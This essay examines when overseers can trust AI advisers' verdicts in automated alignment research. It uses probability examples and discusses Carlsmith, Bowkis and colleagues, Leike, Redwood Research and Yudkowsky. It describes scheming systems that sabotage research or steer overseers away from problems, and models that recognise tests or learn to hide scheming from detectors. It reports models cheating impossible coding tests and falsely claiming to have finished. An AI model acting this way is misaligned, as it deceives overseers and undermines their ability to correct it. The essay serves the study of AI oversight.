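Predictions help when it is unclear what a result means. Suppose a model passes an honesty test and an AI adviser says, without a usable explanation, that the model recognised the test. The overseer can ask the adviser what else should happen if that is true. The adviser might predict that the model will lie more often when the questions look like ordinary work. The team can write down this prediction, then disguise the questions and test it.

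A successful prediction is stronger evidence for an interpretation when the result would be unlikely if the interpretation were wrong. If the team gives the adviser's interpretation a 20% chance, and thinks the prediction has a 90% chance of success if the interpretation is right and 10% if it is wrong, a success raises the interpretation's probability to 69%. If lying had a 50% chance of increasing even with the interpretation wrong, the probability would rise only to 31%. Other interpretations may predict the same result, such as that the model finds the disguised questions harder, so a successful prediction usually supports an interpretation less directly than a replication supports a measurement.

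Expert reading depends most on human judgment, and an illegible argument gives the expert little to assess. People can be wrongly confident even in an argument they can read. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from specialists, the company considered at least five of the attempts probably correct, but that one it had been confident about was wrong. Experts caught that error because mathematicians agree on what counts as a gap in a proof. Experts agree less about whether a safety argument has considered every important danger.

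### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary empirical science has no single number to improve, but researchers can run experiments, test predictions and apply standards that their field broadly shares. Conceptual research has neither good experiments nor formal methods to settle disputes. Deciding whether a safety argument is sound, or which future dangers deserve attention, is often conceptual.

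Carlsmith argues that automating empirical research could help with conceptual research. Automated researchers could run many experiments on how to supervise AI systems, how to detect scheming, and whether honesty learned on checkable questions carries over to ones that can't be checked. Overseers might still be unable to check a conceptual argument directly, but they could have better reason to think that the system that wrote it was trying to answer correctly and had shown good judgment on similar questions.

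The main objection is that empirical work already rests on conceptual judgment. Before Chen and colleagues could measure deception, somebody had to decide what counts as deception and whether each benchmark captures it. Team members read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses before admitting each benchmark. In an experiment on detecting scheming, researchers face the harder decision of whether a model they trained to scheme resembles one that learned to scheme on its own. If an automated system makes that decision badly, thousands of careful experiments can repeat the mistake. Overseers who then use those experiments to justify trust in the system's conceptual work would be relying on the judgment they wanted to test.

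The objection doesn't defeat Carlsmith's argument in every case, because experiments can expose bad concepts. Physicists designed the Michelson-Morley experiment assuming that the aether existed, and its result helped end that assumption. Similarly, a poor definition of deception may show up when two tests that should agree give opposite results. But experiments can expose a mistake only if it changes something researchers can observe. If artificial schemers are easy to detect and natural ones are not, experiments on artificial ones will keep succeeding without revealing this difference. Carlsmith's argument is therefore strongest for conceptual questions close to things we can test, and weakest for predictions about systems unlike any researchers have studied.

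### When the choice of what to try matters

An illegible choice of what to try doesn't make a result less sound if people can test the result independently. If an AI system picks one training method out of a thousand on a hunch, and the method works on new tests and in other laboratories, the hunch doesn't make it less effective. The same is true of a proof, or of a reproducible flaw that the system finds in another model.

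Checking the result is not enough when the conclusion depends on what the system did not try. Suppose an agent examines a new model in 500 situations and reports no dangerous behavior. If someone had drawn those situations at random from the ones the model will meet in use, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.6%. That limit does not hold if the agent chose them using judgment that nobody can follow. The agent may have looked in the most revealing places, or it may have missed the one kind of request that triggers dangerous behavior. Repeating the same 500 tests would confirm the report but would not show whether the agent had missed something.

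Chen and colleagues let agents choose how to train a model, but people chose the benchmarks and hid one of them. An agent that chose both the method and the test might settle on a measure that its method happens to improve. Overseers can prevent this by fixing the measure beforehand, but only if they know what to measure, and for the safety of a new system they often don't.

A third difficulty is that a research programme can overlook approaches and problems even if all its results are sound. When Chen's agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one earlier approach, training the model on its own improved answers. The tests could show that a method worked, but not whether an approach that no agent tried would have worked better. For alignment failures that lack a benchmark, the agents had no score to improve. A scheming system could exploit this without falsifying any data,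 by proposing useful, reproducible experiments on every problem except the one it wanted people to overlook.

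## Deciding when to defer in alignment research

How sure an overseer needs to be of a verdict depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose that acting on the verdict brings a gain B if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, both measured against what the overseer would otherwise have done. If the verdict has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it is worth *p*B − (1 − *p*)L on average. This is more than zero when

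*p* > L/(L + B)

Suppose a system recommends a research direction that will save the team four weeks if the system is right and waste two weeks if it is wrong. The threshold is 2/(2 + 4), or 1/3, so the recommendation can be worth following even if it is probably wrong. In the opening case, the team has to run one of the two experiments. If either wrong choice would be equally bad, L equals B and the threshold is 1/2. An adviser that is right only slightly more than half the time is then worth following, unless the team's own judgment is better.

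Suppose the verdict is that a new model is safe to release, and that a failure would do a thousand times as much harm as a successful release would do good. The threshold is then 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. If the overseer has only the adviser's record to go on, the rule of three requires about 3,000 relevant cases without a failure for 95% confidence. An overseer who wanted only a best estimate and began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would need about 1,000. No record of safety verdicts will be that long, so a record can't justify this decision by itself.

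The adviser's warnings need much less support to justify a delay than its assurances need to justify a release. If the adviser calls the model dangerous without explaining why, the team should delay the release unless it is still more than 99.9% sure that the model is safe. Even if nine in ten of the adviser's warnings are false alarms, a 10% chance of danger is enough reason to wait. An adviser that warned about every model would be useless, though, because its warnings would carry no information.

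### Why AI-written safety assessments may mislead

Bowkis and colleagues ask whether developers could reach the necessary confidence by having AI agents do the research. They consider a plan in which people and one generation of agents study how to align the next and produce a safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which help to assess their own successors.

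The plan could fail because the first agents scheme and sabotage the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next generation, in which case the developer at least knows there is a problem. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that agents with no hidden aims could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

They attribute the problem to two tasks that are hard to supervise. One is judging how much substitute measures, such as honesty tests, reveal about whether a powerful model would do serious harm. The other is combining many uncertain results into one estimate. A mistake in combining them can make the estimate wrong even if every paper behind it is right.

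In most sciences, later work can correct such a mistake, as it did with the aether, and the delay does little harm. But an overly optimistic safety assessment may lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, contrasts this with capabilities research, where a bad idea may ruin a training run but the developer can try again. A commenter on the essay adds that developers can eventually measure capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but have only fallible human judgment to measure alignment.

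Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers get safe feedback from weaker models, and say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. But they doubt that methods tested on models weaker than people will keep working on models stronger than people.

Human researchers make mistakes too, so the case against automation depends on whether AI mistakes will be harder for reviewers to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that they will be.

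Optimisation pressure from training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 80 of which reviewers would recognise, and training removes nine-tenths of those 80. The system now makes 28 errors, and reviewers will recognise 8 of them. Its work has improved, but the same 20 errors still get past review. Because reviewers now catch 29% of the errors instead of 80%, they may take a nearly clean review as a better sign than it is. More errors will get past them if training also teaches the system to make its errors look convincing.

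AI agents may also make alien mistakes, which reviewers miss because no person would make them. An agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested would then know what the test was for. A reviewer who thought to look could easily fix that. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent could reveal a test's purpose in a way no reviewer would think to check.

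Another reason is that copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, because they share weights and training data. Independent groups of human researchers make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. The volume of AI research adds to the difficulty, because reviewers have less time for each paper and more possible connections between papers to track.

Finally, the solution to aligning a very capable system may depend on arguments that people can't evaluate, which is the most serious form of illegible judgment. The other four problems could arise in papers that everyone can read. More time or better reviewers would help with those, but extra time won't reveal an error in an argument that no reviewer can follow.

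Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to begin designing the measures developers use to judge alignment. A flaw in such a measure would then affect all the research that tries to improve it.

Their evidence from current models supports only part of this forecast. When coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes misreport their work on hard tasks, but not that the misreporting is hard to detect, since anyone who knows a task is impossible can see that a claim to have finished it is false. To test the forecast directly, researchers could give reviewers human and AI papers with known errors and compare how many errors they miss in each group.

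### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Suppose ten studies test whether a new model is safe. Each has a 90% chance of a "safe" result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is dangerous. The overseer initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and all ten results are "safe".

If the studies are independent, each result triples the odds that the model is safe (0.9/0.3). Ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, leaving about a 1 in 59,000 chance that the model is dangerous. That easily meets the threshold for release in the earlier example.

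Now suppose all ten studies rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each study has a 90% chance of a "safe" result whether or not the model is safe. The probability of ten "safe" results is then:

- If the model is safe: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- If the model is dangerous: (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰) + (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.035

The results are only about ten times more likely if the model is safe than if it is dangerous, so the chance of danger is about 1 in 11. No study was badly done. The overseer who calculated 1 in 59,000 was wrong only in treating the studies as independent.

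More studies of the same kind would hardly help. With three, the chance of danger would be about 1 in 8.5, and with a thousand it would still be 1 in 11. Varying the assumptions would help much more. If five of the ten studies rested on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance of danger would fall to about 1 in 94. Twelve studies divided among four such assumptions would lower it to about 1 in 3,200, which is low enough for release.

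The difficulty is knowing which assumptions the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how a model's persona governs its behavior. A reader might notice that, or notice that two papers use the same technique, but would see other connections only by considering a whole group of papers together. These connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will become unreliable at once.

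In an online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one commenter compared this to the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had used data from years in which house prices only rose to estimate how likely loans were to default together. Their models fitted those years well but failed badly when prices fell. Withholding some of the data for testing would not have helped, because it would have come from the same years.

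Giving each study less weight doesn't correct for an assumption that the studies share. Another commenter expected overseers to be less gullible than the paper suggests, because people who know that AI-generated research contains hidden errors will give it less weight. A million AI papers might then persuade them no more than a few thousand human ones would, and the main harm would be wasted research rather than false confidence. That is reasonable to expect of careful overseers, but in the example, an overseer who counted each result as half the evidence it seemed to be would still put the chance of danger at 1 in 244, when it is really 1 in 11. The overseer has to limit the total weight given to similar studies, however many there are.

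An overseer with thousands of papers could ask an agent to pick out the most important ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the overseer would then have to trust the agent's choice, which may itself be illegible, instead of having to combine all the evidence. They suggest that an agent could instead write a few new papers that capture what the whole collection has shown. Developers would score these papers by how well a second agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the originals. People could read the new papers, but a good score would show only that they represented the collection accurately, including any false assumption it rested on.

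People disagree about how much this matters for the future of human judgment. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reports that Carlsmith thinks a case for a system's safety could rest on independent lines of evidence that people can check. Africa concludes that, if so, the field could manage without automating high-level strategic judgment, because people would only have to assemble and weigh the evidence. But weighing the evidence seems to require a great deal of judgment too, since someone must decide whether the lines of evidence are independent.

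### Handing over research in steps

Several researchers think developers can nevertheless hand alignment research to AI systems gradually, testing them at each stage. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that people only need to build a system that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They don't have to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks people will still be able to understand such a system's work, because it will be working at their level in their own field.

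Leike, who works at Anthropic, admits that its researchers spent much of 2025 working on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He proposes ways to make do with a system that lacks research taste. Developers could train it on examples of good taste, let it try many ideas and keep the ones that work, or have it replicate the most interesting results many times. He also notes that decisions about taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time.

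A decision that takes ten minutes can determine what a team does for four months. Repeated replication by the same model also leaves any shared assumption untested. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, objected in a comment on *Alignment is not solved* that every part of research involves fuzzy judgment. Nobody could check every small choice an agent makes. Most probably matter little, but an overseer needs some way to find the few that matter a lot.

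Leike's expectation that people will understand the work may also hold only briefly. An automated researcher that does many papers' worth of work in a week will gain experience much faster than a person, and its sense of what is worth trying may become as hard to put into words as an experienced scientist's. Its developers would then have to rely on that sense to direct the research or give up much of the speed that made automation attractive.

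Carlsmith also wants AI systems to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, but he distinguishes this from a full handover, after which people would no longer help ensure that the research is safe or good. In principle, the systems could work without waiting for approval while people reviewed the results and stepped in when they found a problem.

He says a reader can evaluate research by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. Someone who knows no physics, for example, might trust a textbook because of its authors' reputations and its reviewers. When the work is illegible, the overseer has to depend more on the process. Developers could train a system on physics problems of difficulty 1 and see how it does on difficulty 2, where they can still check the answers. The results would be some evidence of how it will do on difficulty 3, where they can't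 check, but that evidence would be worthless if the system were scheming.

Carlsmith also gives a reason to be optimistic about examining the work itself. Anyone who thinks that people could solve alignment without AI must think that people can recognise a solution. People should then also be able to recognise a solution written by an AI system of about their own ability. But he notes that we usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. We may not have that reason with an AI system, so its work needs closer examination. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

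Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed to take over safety research and strategy, because less capable systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Developers could also defer only on some tasks, for example by leaving strategic decisions to people until later systems became good at them. The hope is that the first systems will be aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so, which the essay calls a "Basin of Good Deference". Its author is fairly confident that something like this exists, but says it is unclear how easy it would be to reach.

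The essay focuses on a developer in a hurry, which changes the stakes calculation. In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the same writer says that giving up control could be right even with a serious chance that the systems are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Suppose that refusing to defer leaves a 5% chance of an equally bad disaster, perhaps because a less careful developer gets ahead, and that deferring would remove this risk. With the earlier figures for a release, the overseer should then defer if the chance that deferring ends in disaster is below about 5.1%, which lowers the required confidence from 99.9% to 94.9%.

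The arithmetic is sound, but it gives a developer who wants to move fast a reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting. Redwood Research says deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. An overseer who uses the lower threshold should therefore have to show that waiting is dangerous and that nobody can make it safer.

### The case against relying on the verdicts

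Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that testing in steps can get started. In the discussion of Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), he asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI system's arguments. If developers reward the arguments they find convincing, training will teach the system to exploit the flaws in their judgment.

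He illustrated this with a foundation that wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away. Whenever it holds an essay contest to find its own mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than the foundation thinks. How could the foundation use those judges to train a system that would tell it the truth? Other commenters said he had misrepresented the real foundation's forecasts, but the question doesn't depend on whether he described them accurately.

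The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer answered that developers could train a system to imitate how people improve their views, rather than the views they hold now. He described starting with a system that simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. Several copies of it would build and check a simulation of him working for six months, which would help to build one of him working for a year, and so on. Each step would be small enough for the previous simulation to check, provided that no simulation was only pretending to be aligned. Clymer thought that preventing this pretence was the main problem left for people to solve.

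Another commenter, apparently the alignment researcher John Wentworth, replied that ten people working for three months can't always do what one person can do in six, because some work has to happen in sequence and much is lost at each handover. He said the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this and it had not worked at all. Clymer conceded that the scheme was inefficient and said he had meant it only as an illustration. He expected developers instead to train systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then adjust them for tasks without.

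That answer doesn't explain why good performance on checkable tasks should carry over to tasks that can't be checked. Clymer thought it would be odd for a system's behavior to change sharply at the handover unless the system had been faking good behavior. One critic responded with the example of a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of an economy and ruins it. The musician was sincerely kind but didn't know how to run an economy. Clymer replied that developers would have to establish separately that a system was as skilled as the best human experts. Nobody knows how to test for that level of skill in judging the safety of new systems.

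Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against systems trained on human approval and weaker where outcomes can correct the judges. Wen and colleagues trained their system on which methods had performed better, and it did better than a panel of researchers. If the foundation had trained a system on how past forecasts turned out, its judges' prejudices would have mattered less. But this kind of training requires questions with known outcomes, so it supports deference about benchmarks much more than about whether an untested kind of system is safe.

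The critics also doubted that developers could learn from their failures. If a detector finds signs of scheming and the developers train the model until the signs disappear, they won't know whether they have removed the scheming or taught the model to hide it. One commenter suggested that developers never train against the detector. They would instead discard the model, train a new one by a different method, and use the detector only to check the result.

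Suppose half of all training methods produce a schemer, and the detector catches four in five schemers and never flags an honest model. If developers pick methods at random until a model passes, the chance that this model is scheming is 1 in 6, however many methods they try. The chance that it is honest is then about 83%, which is much better than 50% but far from 99.9%. The risk of scheming would be higher if developers learned from each failure which methods tend to pass, because some of those methods would be good at producing schemers that the detector misses.

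Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument can still use AI systems for work that people can check. A system can supply a formal proof, point to a reproducible flaw in another model, or produce evidence that a planned system would be dangerous. But the overseer can't accept an unsupported assurance that the planned system is safe. If human experts can't judge its safety either, the consistent conclusion is not to release it. Holding back a safe system would forfeit its benefits, but any threshold of 99.9% has that drawback.

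### Judging the delegation instead of the system

Both sides of that dispute want to know whether a system is aligned, but an overseer could instead ask whether the conditions for delegating a particular task to it are in place. Scientists constantly use results they have never replicated, which they can do because other scientists can question those results and hold their authors responsible. Nobody can hold an AI system responsible this way, but people could still require it to behave predictably in unusual cases, make sensible choices where its instructions run out, and let them find and correct its mistakes. Lange's four grounds for withholding deference provide a similar check on single verdicts.

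This approach lets an overseer grant some kinds of authority and withhold others. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A team might trust a system to report its results honestly but still not let it set the research agenda.

The overseer has to verify these conditions too, which is difficult. Knowing that a system will behave predictably in unusual cases requires knowing how it generalises, which is much of what made alignment hard to verify. A system that recognises tests can also hide the mistakes that people are supposed to correct. *Automation collapse* raises a similar problem for plans that outsource alignment research to a controlling AI agent. To be confident in the results, people must either understand afterward what the agent did or have good reason to think that the whole arrangement is safe. In the second case, they have already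 designed a safe and highly capable AI system, which is what they wanted to outsource.

The argument is convincing for a complete handover but less so for limited tasks. If the system's mistakes show up within a week and the team can undo them, people can check whether they are able to find and correct those mistakes. Under those conditions, they can let the system rank cheap experiments without having solved alignment, but they can't delegate the final decision on releasing a powerful model in the same way, because a mistake may show up too late to correct.

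### What an overseer can do now

Logging the system's predictions is the easiest measure to adopt. Before each experiment, the team records the system's verdict, its stated probability, the model version, and what result would prove the verdict wrong. Team members write down their own predictions first. After eighty predictions, the team could easily tell an adviser that is right 90% of the time (about 72 correct) from one that is right 70% of the time (about 56 correct). That is enough to decide whose ranking of cheap experiments to follow, but it does little to support a verdict that needs 99.9% confidence.

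Bowkis and colleagues suggest building such a record from research projects that finished after the system's training data ended. The team would give the system a project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point, ask it to continue, and compare its choices with what the researchers did and found. Because the results already exist, the team could collect many cases quickly without waiting for new experiments. But none of the cases would involve a model that researchers haven't studied yet, which is the kind a safety assessment concerns.

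Planted errors test the reviewers as well as the system. In a proposal by Bowkis and colleagues, one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The results can also give a rough estimate of how many unplanted errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors and 8 unplanted ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 10 unplanted errors and 2 remain. If reviewers find unplanted errors only half as often, there were about 20 and 12 remain. The second case is more worrying, and also quite likely, because people or agents will tend to plant kinds of errors that somebody has thought of. A scheming system might also recognise the exercise and help honestly only while it lasts.

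In the online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, a commenter who works on verifying AI in physical machines recommended a method from that field. Engineers list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and keep searching for kinds they have missed. This would let an overseer see which kinds of situation were skipped by the agent that tested a model in 500 situations of its own choosing. The commenter acknowledged that such a list is never complete and can't show whether a test is relevant to alignment. Another commenter had built a tool that displays the assumptions and data that several AI research projects share and lets users rerun a result with one click. The tool would directly address the problem of the ten studies, but its maker had not yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working.

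Deferring requires less confidence when the decision can be reversed, because the possible loss is smaller. If the team can recognise a bad research direction after half a week and drop it, a direction that might save four weeks is worth trying even if its chance of success is only 1 in 9. Similarly, if a developer can restrict a new model's release so that the loss from a failure would be 20 times the benefit instead of 1,000 times, the threshold falls to about 95%. By the rule of three, reaching that threshold takes about 63 clean cases instead of 3,000. No developer has even 63 for safety verdicts, but other evidence could plausibly make up the difference. The larger loss becomes possible again if the model can get around the restrictions or persuade people to lift them too early.

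A commitment is also reversible only if people can still take the work back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes human competence after a handover as a stock that people use up without replacing. They may keep writing competent-sounding reviews long after they can no longer produce equivalent work. If the AI systems perform well, nothing exposes the loss, and maintaining human skills begins to look like a waste of money. The fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate may be a small example of this danger.

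To keep the loss from going unnoticed, a laboratory could test its reviewers a few times a year on finding planted errors without AI help, and track their scores. It could also reserve some projects for people to plan and carry out themselves. This would slow research, and a laboratory in a race would be tempted to drop it first. Africa argues that researchers with good judgment become more valuable as AI makes experiments cheaper to run, and advises funders to spend on such people rather than on the capacity to run experiments. The advice makes sense for the next few years, but researchers develop much of their judgment by running experiments and seeing them fail. If funders stop paying beginners to do that work, there may be fewer people later who can tell when an AI system's judgment is wrong.
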